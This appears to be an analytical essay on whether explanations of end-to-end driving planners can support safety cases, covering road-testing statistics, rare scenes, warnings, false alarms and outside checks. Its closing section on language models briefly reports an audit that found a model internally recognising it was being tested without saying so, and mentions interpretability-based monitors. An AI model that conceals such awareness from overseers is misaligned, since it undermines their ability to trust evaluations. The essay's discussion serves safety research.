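Finding faults requires the least from an explanation because engineers can check every suspicion. If a feature seems to respond to shadows, they can erase the shadow from some test images and run the planner again. If the planned path stays the same, they have lost only an afternoon's work. The discovery that the planner iPad ignores its rear camera was of this kind, and it did not require naming any features.

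Atakishiyev and colleagues give another example, from a simulated car that had learned by trial and error to follow the vehicle in front. SHAP, a method that divides credit for a decision among its inputs, showed that the gap and the two cars' forward speeds mattered most and that their sideways speeds hardly mattered. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that engineers could therefore drop the sideways speeds. Testing this first would be wise, since an input that matters little on average might be vital in the rare case where the car ahead swerves.

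For investigations, they discuss the "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and nobody sees it. They propose a log that pairs each action with an explanation, and say investigators would ask whether the car kept to the speed limit, detected the girl, braked, stopped afterwards and called for help. Investigators could answer most of these questions from an ordinary log of speed, detections and brake commands. But an end-to-end model's log might contain no detections, and even if it did, it would not show why the planner kept driving after the car detected someone.

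An investigator who had the latent vector could at least rerun the planner from the moment before the crash. If raising the "vehicle ahead" feature to its usual strength makes the planner stop, the feature being too weak probably contributed to the crash. Saving the vector would take little storage. SMTS, the small planner that Gagvani and colleagues built, has a latent vector of 384 numbers, so saving it ten times a second at four bytes per number would take about 15 kilobytes a second.

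### How far road testing can go

The mileage problem is the best-supported part of the argument. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet must drive without a failure to show that its failure rate is below some limit. If $R$ is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure and $C$ is the desired confidence, the distance in miles is

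$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives $R = 1 - 1.09\times10^{-8}$. For 95% confidence,

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{-2.996}{-1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the required distance. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating to within 20% a death rate similar to that of human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles. If a car were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this.

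In 2016 these distances looked out of reach, because Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's fleet, probably the most experienced in the world, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly RAND's figure, but distance alone does not show that Waymo's fatality rate is as low as that of human drivers. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. At the national human rate, we would expect only about three deaths over that distance. The national rate also includes motorways, where Waymo has driven little.

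Waymo's driving record is long enough to be informative about injuries. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent. These are Waymo's own figures, but it publishes the data behind them.

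An independent study supports this, finding 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a limitation, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

These statistics reduce Waymo's need for explanations, but they accumulated only after release and combine many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would reduce the statistical power of the comparison. A manufacturer with a new planner, or a new version of an old one, starts with far fewer relevant miles.

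Simulation can fill part of this gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Engineers can simulate rare events as often as they like, but only events that someone has recorded or imagined. Kalra and Paddock also recommend such methods, but expect uncertainty to remain when autonomous vehicles are released. Further evidence is therefore needed, but this does not show that explanations can supply it.

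### Whether a name still holds in a rare scene

People name features by looking mostly at ordinary scenes. The Waymo dataset of unusual situations covers events that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. If the label "vehicle ahead" were right in every ordinary scene and wrong in every unusual one, its overall accuracy would still be above 99.97%. A safety case depends on the label being right in the unusual scenes, which barely affect overall accuracy.

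In the robot-arm experiments, features that researchers had selected in one set of scenes still redirected the arm in new ones, so a feature's name can remain accurate when the scene changes. But the new scenes contained the same kind of task, with two objects on a table. A van lying on its side, or a lorry carrying a stack of cars, differs from the usual rear view of a vehicle much more than those scenes differed from each other. Some features also respond to a narrower range of situations than their names suggest. In the motion-forecasting study by Motzkus and colleagues, one seemed to respond to a single recorded scenario.

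Manufacturers could test the features' names directly in rare scenes. If a feature gave the right reading in all 300 staged scenes, this would rule out error rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. Staging 300 overturned vans in simulation is much easier than driving 275 million miles. But manufacturers could also use the same scenes to check whether the car stops, which is what the safety case is about.

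An explanation can add to the safety case if it allows results from one kind of scene to count for another. Suppose a manufacturer wants to test five colours of van, four kinds of light and three road layouts, which makes 60 combinations, or 18,000 runs at 300 runs each. If experiments on the network showed that a van's colour never affects the planned path, 12 combinations and 3,600 runs would be enough. This is probably the most useful contribution an explanation could make before release. But it is very hard to show that colour never matters, because it might affect the path through any part of the network, including parts that nobody has named.

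### How much of the decision the names must cover

A safety case needs more than named features that explain a high share of the braking on average. A car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake at 3.9 m/s² to stop within the 25 m before the stopped van. Suppose the named features contribute 4.5 m/s² of braking, and the unnamed rest of the latent vector usually adds or subtracts no more than 0.3 m/s². The car then stops in time, and the named features account for over 90% of the braking. But if the unnamed part subtracts 1.5 m/s² in one scene out of 10,000, the car brakes at only 3.0 m/s² in that scene and hits the van at about 24 km/h. The manufacturer therefore needs an upper limit on how much braking the unnamed part can take away, and no study of a driving model has produced one.

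CW-Net, the planner with named concepts, avoids this problem at its last step, but the names themselves are unreliable because its concept classifier was often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5's written reasons explain less of its driving, since its path depends far more on the camera images than on the text.

Evidence about named features covers an unknown fraction of the planner, so a manufacturer would still need to test the complete system. No safety case accounts for everything, and brakes and tyres also pass on the basis of tests, but brake tests cover the whole brake.

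Engineers need to understand much less of the network to find a fault than to rule one out. A single feature that makes the car speed up at red lights is enough to stop a release, but showing that no such feature exists would require understanding nearly all of the network. Explanations can therefore justify stopping a release long before engineers know enough to use them as evidence of safety.

### The time left to act

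At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 m every second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to read a warning, understand it and move a foot to the brake travels about 21 m before the car begins to slow. Firm braking at 7 m/s² takes another 14 m. A warning about a stopped van therefore has to appear when the car is at least 35 m from it, and most drivers would need more time if they had been looking elsewhere.

Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment that compared warning drivers four seconds and seven seconds before they had to take over. With four seconds' warning, drivers reacted faster but took over less well. At 50 km/h, a car travels 56 m in four seconds and 97 m in seven.

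An explanation also takes longer to understand than a beep. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, point out that drivers receive explanations under time pressure and with divided attention, so even a correct explanation can fail if its wording is complicated. They propose tracking the driver's gaze and explaining only what the driver has missed. If the driver is already looking at the pedestrian the car is slowing for, an explanation only adds to what the driver has to read.

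The planner's features may not signal a hazard early enough anyway. In the driving policies that Jeon and colleagues probed, the signal for the vehicle the car was about to hit became clearly concentrated only in the last second before impact. At 50 km/h that leaves 14 m, and the car needs all of it to brake, so even an instant automatic response would barely prevent the crash. Those policies did not use cameras, so camera-based planners might behave differently.

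Drivers have a better chance with faults that develop slowly. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a test in which security researchers put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read the limit as 85 and accelerated. They suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would let a passenger step in. At a gentle 2 m/s², the car would take more than three seconds to gain 15 mph, so the passenger would have some time to react. But the message would only need to show the speed limit the car had read, which doesn't require an explanation of the planner.

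Software can react much faster than a person, and in a robotaxi it usually has to, because nobody is at the wheel. A software monitor needs a number that reliably rises before danger, but it could work without anyone understanding that number or naming the model's features. The risk score that Yang and colleagues derived from heat maps is a number of this kind, although it takes far too long to compute for use on the road. Naming features may still help engineers design a monitor and find out why it fails.

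### False alarms and misplaced trust

CW-Net's concept classifier has the only published error rates for a named-concept display that has run in a real car. Its precision was 23% and its recall 77%. The researchers built it to explain the planner and did not propose it as an alarm. An alarm with the same precision and recall would sound about 335 times for every 100 real events. About 258 of those alarms would be false, and it would still miss 23 of the events.

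Whether the car should respond to such an alarm depends on how much harm the response prevents and how much it causes. Braking hard at every alarm prevents some crashes but risks others, because a following driver may not expect a car to stop on an empty road. With 23% precision, there are 77 false alarms for every 23 correct ones, so braking lowers the overall risk only if a correct response prevents at least 3.3 times as much harm as a false one causes. Slowing slightly might meet this condition when an emergency stop would not.

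Dangerous events are also rare, which makes even 23% precision difficult to reach. Suppose danger is present in one of every 10,000 checks the monitor makes on the planner, and the monitor catches 77% of these cases. To keep its precision at 23%, it can raise a false alarm in only about one of every 3,900 safe checks. If CW-Net's published figures all describe the same set of judgements, its classifier reported a concept in about half the cases where that concept was absent. An alarm for dangers this rare would need a false-alarm rate roughly 2,000 times lower.

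A driver who hears many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. A persuasive explanation creates the opposite danger, overtrust. Suppose an attentive driver catches 80 of 100 dangerous events, and an alarm catches 77 independently of the driver. Together they miss about five. If the driver stops watching and waits for the alarm, they miss 23, which is more than the 20 the driver would have missed alone.

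User studies show that explanations can raise trust, but give less information about whether they raise it too far. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a study, partly on real roads, of explanations displayed on a car's windscreen. Passengers trusted the car more and felt safer, especially when the display adapted to the level of risk. Rakotonirainy and colleagues cite another study, in which people trusted the car most when it explained how the objects it had detected affected its behaviour, even though this increased their mental workload. More trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. To measure overtrust, researchers would have to include trips on which the car makes mistakes and check whether people with explanations intervene less often than people without them.

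Kuznietsov and colleagues hope that explanations will match users' trust to what the car can do. CW-Net provides some evidence for this, since its explanations made the safety driver more cautious around a cyclist and helped correct mistaken beliefs in the online study.

False explanations could have the opposite effect. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed six driving scenes to Video-LLaVA, a general video question-answering model, and asked about the car's behaviour. It answered correctly in three. In two others they asked misleading questions, and the model invented a reason for a left turn when the car was turning right and described a red light that wasn't there. In the last scene the car drove through a red light, and the model said the light was turning green. Six hand-picked scenes cannot give an error rate, and the model was not connected to a planner. But a mistake like the last one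 would be especially dangerous on a driver display, because it would reassure the driver just when they needed to intervene.

### Checks and statistics instead of explanations

Many engineers would solve the problem from outside the network, without needing to know what any feature in the planner represents. A rule-based check uses the planned path and an independent list of nearby objects to calculate whether the car could still stop in time. With braking of 7 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop. If the planned path would bring it closer than that to a stopped van without slowing, the check overrides the planner. After release, crash statistics show whether the whole system works.

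There are good reasons for this view. This kind of check reacts within a fraction of a second, and engineers can examine its rules line by line. Atakishiyev and colleagues also mention research that applies formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, to planning fail-safe manoeuvres. In CW-Net's cyclist case, a separate emergency brake, not the explanation, prevented the collision.

A check's main weakness is that it may fail at the same time as the planner. Suppose the planner fails to stop for one in 10,000 stopped vehicles, and the check misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, the car hits one stopped vehicle in a million. But if low sun causes a tenth of the planner's failures and blinds the check's camera at the same moments, the rate is at least one in 100,000. Using a different type of sensor for the check would reduce this risk more than explaining the planner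 would. A rule-based check also covers only what its rules describe. It can prevent a collision with a van, but it may have no rule for a police officer waving the car into the opposite lane.

Crash statistics are a weaker basis for release decisions, and Waymo doesn't use them that way. It states that its published record is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Before each release, it relies on a safety case with acceptance criteria and tests, and afterwards it uses the crash record to check that this process works. Waymo has perhaps the best statistics in the industry, so if it needs additional evidence, other companies do too. But the additional evidence Waymo describes consists of tests and methods for assessing the car's behaviour, and Waymo doesn't mention explanations of single decisions.

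Outside checks and behavioural tests currently have much better support than named features as ways to approve a car and guard it on the road. They are less useful to an engineer who has to repair the planner. If a check overrides the planner 40 times in a month, the engineer knows that something is wrong and can see from the recordings where it happened, but still has to find out what the planner was responding to.

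### The same question for language models

Developers of large language models have far more experience with these tools, and they use them mainly to find faults. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe another's internal vectors in words, and a second to reconstruct the vectors from the description. The AI company Anthropic used this method in an audit before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so in its text. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

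Detection is harder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models. In cars too, named features might well help engineers find a problem while a trained classifier does better at detecting it on the road.

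Two leading research groups have also given up complete explanation as their main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards safety work that can have an effect within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

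Developers also have a stronger reason to look inside language models than inside driving models. Lindsey is concerned that newer language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may reveal less over time. A driving planner outputs a path a few seconds long, which software outside the network can compare with the positions of nearby vehicles, kerbs and cyclists before the car has moved a metre.
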